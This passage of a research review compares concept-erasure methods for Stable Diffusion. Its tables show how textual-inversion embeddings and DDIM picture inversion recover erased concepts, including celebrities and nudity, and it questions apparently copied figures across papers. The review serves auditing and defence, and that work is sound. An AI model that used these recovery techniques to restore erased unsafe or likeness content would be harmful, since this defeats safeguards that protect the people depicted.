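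The benchmark's white-box test runs textual inversion on the erased model. It learns a separate vector from each reference image, so the result for a class doesn't depend on a single vector, as it does in STEREO's CCE tests. Receler produced the erased class in 56.00% of the images generated in this test, compared with 91.07% for ESD and 90.40% for UCE. In the black-box test, which uses vectors learned on the original model, Receler's rate was 12.40%.

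| Erased class | Ordinary prompts | White-box embeddings | Black-box embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0% | 92.0% | 1.3% |
| truck | 15.3% | 90.0% | 20.7% |
| automobile | 50.7% | 89.3% | 64.0% |
| ship | 26.7% | 82.7% | 10.7% |
| airplane | 6.7% | 50.0% | 8.7% |
| deer | 5.3% | 41.3% | 1.3% |
| cat | 6.7% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| frog | 25.3% | 34.7% | 16.7% |
| horse | 8.7% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| bird | 2.7% | 18.0% | 0.7% |

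Receler's results on ordinary prompts did little to predict whether a concept could be recovered. On those prompts, it seemed to have erased both dogs and birds almost completely, but learned embeddings brought back dogs in 92% of images and birds in 18%. Each class has its own trained eraser, so some of this difference may come from chance in training. Training several dog erasers from different random starts would show how much the results vary by chance.

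The black-box embeddings were a weak attack, recovering the concept less often than ordinary prompts did. *M-ErasureBench* strengthened the attack by adding slight random noise to the reference images before learning the embeddings. This raised the recovery rate from 41.20% to 74.00% for ESD, but only to 15.07% for Receler. Automobiles were again the exception, at 78%.

An embedding made for the original Stable Diffusion would therefore usually fail to restore an erased object in a hosted Receler model. Someone with the erased model's files could train a new embedding that often works. An auditor who tests only embeddings made for other models would miss this weakness.

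### Starting from a picture

Image-editing tools often begin with an existing picture instead of random noise. *M-ErasureBench* simulates this with DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find a noisy latent from which the model can rebuild the picture. Each step first estimates the clean latent, then adds back slightly more noise:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ

zₜ₊₁ = √ᾱₜ₊₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁) · ε

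Here ε is the network's noise prediction, ẑ₀ is the estimate of the clean latent, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise increases. Because the procedure adds the predicted noise instead of random noise, the final latent still contains information about the picture.

The researchers inverted pictures of each erased class into latents, then generated new images from those latents with four prompts. They used the erased model for the inversion in the white-box version and the original model in the black-box version. The table gives the share of generated images that contained the erased class.

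| Prompt | Receler, white-box | Receler, black-box | ESD, white-box | ESD, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 94.4% | 79.0% | 92.9% | 57.3% |
| "image" | 77.3% | 44.8% | 70.7% | 40.7% |
| "object" | 56.9% | 54.4% | 55.7% | 53.1% |
| name of the class | 59.7% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 39.5% |

Receler did no better than ESD in most of these tests, and much worse with an empty prompt in the black-box version. Its adversarial training varies the prompt but always starts from random noise, so the eraser never trains on a latent made from a picture of the target. Its training prompts always contain the concept's name, so it never trains on an empty prompt either.

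A second table in the paper lists Receler's white-box result for the class name as 70.0% instead of 59.7%. The 70.0% average includes figures for frogs, horses and ships that are identical to UCE's, so 59.7% is probably correct.

The 94.4% result is less alarming than it looks, because generation roughly undoes the inversion when the same network runs in both directions with an empty prompt. Even a network that had never learned what a dog is might reproduce the picture of a dog it was given. Running the test on pictures of something the original model can't draw from a prompt would show how much of the result is reconstruction. The black-box result for the class name is more informative, because the original model makes the latent and the prompt gives the eraser something to act on. Receler's rate in that test was 28.0%, nearly twice its rate with ordinary prompts.

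Moon and colleagues also tried an attack that starts from a picture, with milder results. The attack recovered unsafe content from Receler in 36.0% of images, compared with 52.3% for the original model, but recovered celebrities, styles and characters in only 1% to 3%. The two tests use different concepts and different ways of turning the picture into a starting point.

How much this failure matters depends on the product. A photo editor that returns the dog a user uploaded reveals nothing new. But if the user uploads a picture of a real person and the editor produces altered versions, it does something the erasure may have been meant to prevent. An audit of a text-to-image service would not detect this, so a photo editor built on the same model needs its own test.

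*M-ErasureBench* proposes a partial remedy that works during generation. It uses attention maps to locate the target and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. This lowered Receler's white-box rate with an empty prompt from 94.4% to 42.2%, but someone who controls the software could skip the step.

### RACE and STEREO in fresh runs

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most useful outside test of RACE and STEREO. They trained RACE from its public code and reimplemented STEREO to compare both with their own method, SuMa. For each erased concept, they ran CCE and generated 200 images from the learned vector. Each cell below gives the result for the original model, then RACE, then STEREO, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

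| Erased concepts | CCE ASR | UnlearnDiff ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog breed, garbage truck, golf ball | 84%, 74%, 5% | 74%, 17%, 5% | 17.04, 26.34, 27.33 |
| three celebrities | 91%, 78%, 2% | 86%, 47%, 3% | 17.04, 24.32, 26.33 |
| Van Gogh | 86%, 82%, 0% | 82%, 6%, 0% | 17.04, 21.32, 28.04 |
| Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse, R2D2 | 97%, 95%, 3% | 94%, 6%, 5% | 17.04, 24.32, 27.04 |

RACE gave little protection against learned embeddings for any of these concepts. It resisted UnlearnDiff well except on celebrities, an exception Nguyen's group attributes to the subtlety of facial features. Its 6% for Van Gogh under UnlearnDiff is close to the 4% in the RACE paper, so the outside version seems to have been trained properly. STEREO resisted both attacks on all the concepts. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were similar.

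On plain prompts that named the target, RACE failed at most 9% of the time and STEREO at most 2%. A user typing the concept's name would hardly notice the difference, which would become clear only when someone ran textual inversion on the erased weights.

Nguyen's group also found that STEREO's protection can depend sharply on the number of learned tokens. They collected tokens by alternating textual inversion with erasure, then used them in STEREO's final stage. Attacks succeeded 85.32% of the time on average when that stage erased two tokens, but only 3.21% when it erased three. Srivatsan and colleagues had reached 4.21% for nudity with two learned tokens. The counts may not be equivalent, because STEREO also erases the concept's own name, while Nguyen's group lists only learned tokens. Nguyen's group also used a different erasure method to collect the tokens. Even so, a developer who copies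 the two-token setting for a new concept could end up with an unprotected model that passes every test with ordinary prompts.

### Figures that repeat STEREO's own

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) lists STEREO with an ASR of 4.21% under UnlearnDiff, 2.10% under Ring-A-Bell and 4.21% under CCE, and an FID of 15.70. All four figures match the STEREO paper exactly, as do the attack results for the original model, ESD, RECE and AdvUnlearn. The matching results include AdvUnlearn's 3.40% under UnlearnDiff, which can't come from a full set of 95 prompts. The table therefore adds new evidence about BARRIER but not about STEREO.

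*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) is a less clear case. It compares its own method, PARSE, with RACE, STEREO and others on nudity, Van Gogh and garbage trucks. For nudity, it reports that CCE has an ASR of 84.01% against RACE and 5.43% against STEREO, while UnlearnDiff has 32.17% and 5.41%. The decimals differ from those in the STEREO paper, so the results were not copied directly, but many are remarkably close, even where the erased object is different. The table gives the CCE success rates.

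| Model | STEREO paper, tench | PARSE paper, garbage truck | STEREO paper, Van Gogh | PARSE paper, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.20% | 97.14% | 68.00% | 65.50% |
| ESD | 98.80% | 93.81% | 28.00% | 27.20% |
| RACE | 92.60% | 92.70% | 95.60% | 95.50% |
| RECE | 93.60% | 92.74% | 55.20% | 55.30% |
| AdvUnlearn | 91.00% | 91.32% | 51.80% | 54.88% |
| STEREO | 9.78% | 9.76% | 17.00% | 16.89% |

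The success rates for tench and garbage trucks agree to within one percentage point for five of the six models. This is surprising because the two objects have little in common and each rate depends on a separately learned vector. When Nguyen and colleagues erased garbage trucks, CCE succeeded 68% of the time against RACE and 2% against STEREO. For Van Gogh, they measured 0% against STEREO and Xiang and colleagues measured 4%, which is the sort of variation to expect from new runs. The similarity between the tench and garbage truck rates may be a coincidence, but the PARSE figures deserve less weight as independent confirmation until someone can check the underlying images.

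In any literature review, matching decimals across several rows suggest copying, especially when they include an odd value or an error. Counting each paper as a separate replication would make the evidence for STEREO look stronger than it is.

### How much STEREO damages other content

Nguyen's group and Saha's group both conclude that STEREO trades image quality for robustness, but their results differ on how much quality it loses. STEREO raised FID by between 9.29 and 11.00 points in Nguyen's test, but in Saha's test it raised FID by 2.48 for nudity, 2.02 for Van Gogh and 2.19 for garbage trucks. The results also differ on whether STEREO reduces quality more than RACE. STEREO had the higher FID for all four groups of concepts in Nguyen's test, but in Saha's test RACE had the higher FID for nudity (20.38 against 16.71) and garbage trucks (17.74 against 16.42).

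Differences between versions of STEREO may explain part of this. For nudity, the 2024 version had an FID of 25.44, compared with 15.70 for the 2025 version. The reimplementation by Nguyen and colleagues behaves more like the earlier version. But they cite the 2025 paper and say they checked their reimplementation against reported results, so the cause could also be the anchor prompts or other settings they chose for new concepts.

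These FID figures don't directly measure how well a model still draws related content. The evidence on that consists mainly of sample images. Saha and colleagues show that after several methods erase garbage trucks, the model also fails to draw a tow truck. Nguyen's group describes STEREO's images under the CCE attack as meaningless for most of the concepts shown. To the person generating them, such images would look like the output of a broken model rather than a successful safety measure. Running the pinpoint-ness test on STEREO and RACE would quantify the damage and allow a comparison with Receler.

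### A chart of fifteen methods

Saha and colleagues come closest to a common test, with a chart that plots 15 methods under four attacks: CCE, UnlearnDiff, paraphrased prompts, and prompts for neighbouring concepts. They describe Receler as broadly vulnerable and STEREO as one of the few methods that balance robustness and quality well. Moon and colleagues had ranked Receler first for robustness to attacks, but they compared only seven methods, not including STEREO, and didn't use a learned-embedding attack.

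The chart summarises each result with a score that combines robustness r and quality q:

r = 1 − ASR/100

q = 1 / (1 + log(1 + FID))

score = 2rq / (r + q)

The logarithm makes this score insensitive to loss of image quality. With an ASR of 5% and natural logarithms, doubling the FID from 14 to 28 lowers the score only from 0.42 to 0.37. A model could therefore score well while producing visibly worse images, so it is better to look at the ASR and FID separately.

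### Suppressed or removed

The CCE results suggest that RACE is close to what Lu and colleagues call avoidance, in which a model steers away from a concept but can still generate it. In Nguyen's test, a learned embedding recovered the concept from RACE nearly as often as from the original model. Receler can't count as removal because it leaves the original weights intact. White-box embeddings can easily get the model to draw dogs and trucks even with the eraser in place.

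STEREO is harder to classify. Its low CCE rates are consistent with removal of the concept, as is its damage to other content, which Lu and colleagues expect removal to cause. But the rates could also be low because STEREO blocks more inputs, while an untested attack could still recover the concept.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support the idea of a larger blocked set. They learned many tokens for the same concept from the original model. When they erased one, the others, whose cosine similarity to it was between 0.6 and 1, stopped working too. Textual inversion on the erased model then found a new working token whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers repeated this cycle and measured the cosine similarity between each later token and its projection onto the space spanned by the earlier ones, using the same kind of projection as SuMa. Once three tokens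 defined the space, the average exceeded 0.6. With three vectors of 768 numbers, the average would be about 0.06 for random directions, so the later tokens share much with the earlier ones. Some of that similarity may come from the search procedure, since SuMa starts every inversion from the word "toy". A search from another starting word might find tokens further away.

In another experiment, they found a single token close to all three learned tokens and erased it with AC. The three learned tokens stopped working, but new CCE and UnlearnDiff attacks still succeeded, which shows that blocking known tokens is not enough. An auditor who tried only the developer's stored tokens would have passed this model.

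Tests that change the model as well as its input would give stronger evidence that a concept has been removed. An auditor could fine-tune the erased model on a few pictures of the concept, then do the same with a model that was never trained on such pictures. If the erased model recovered the concept in far fewer steps than the other model needed to learn it, much of what it originally learned would still be there.
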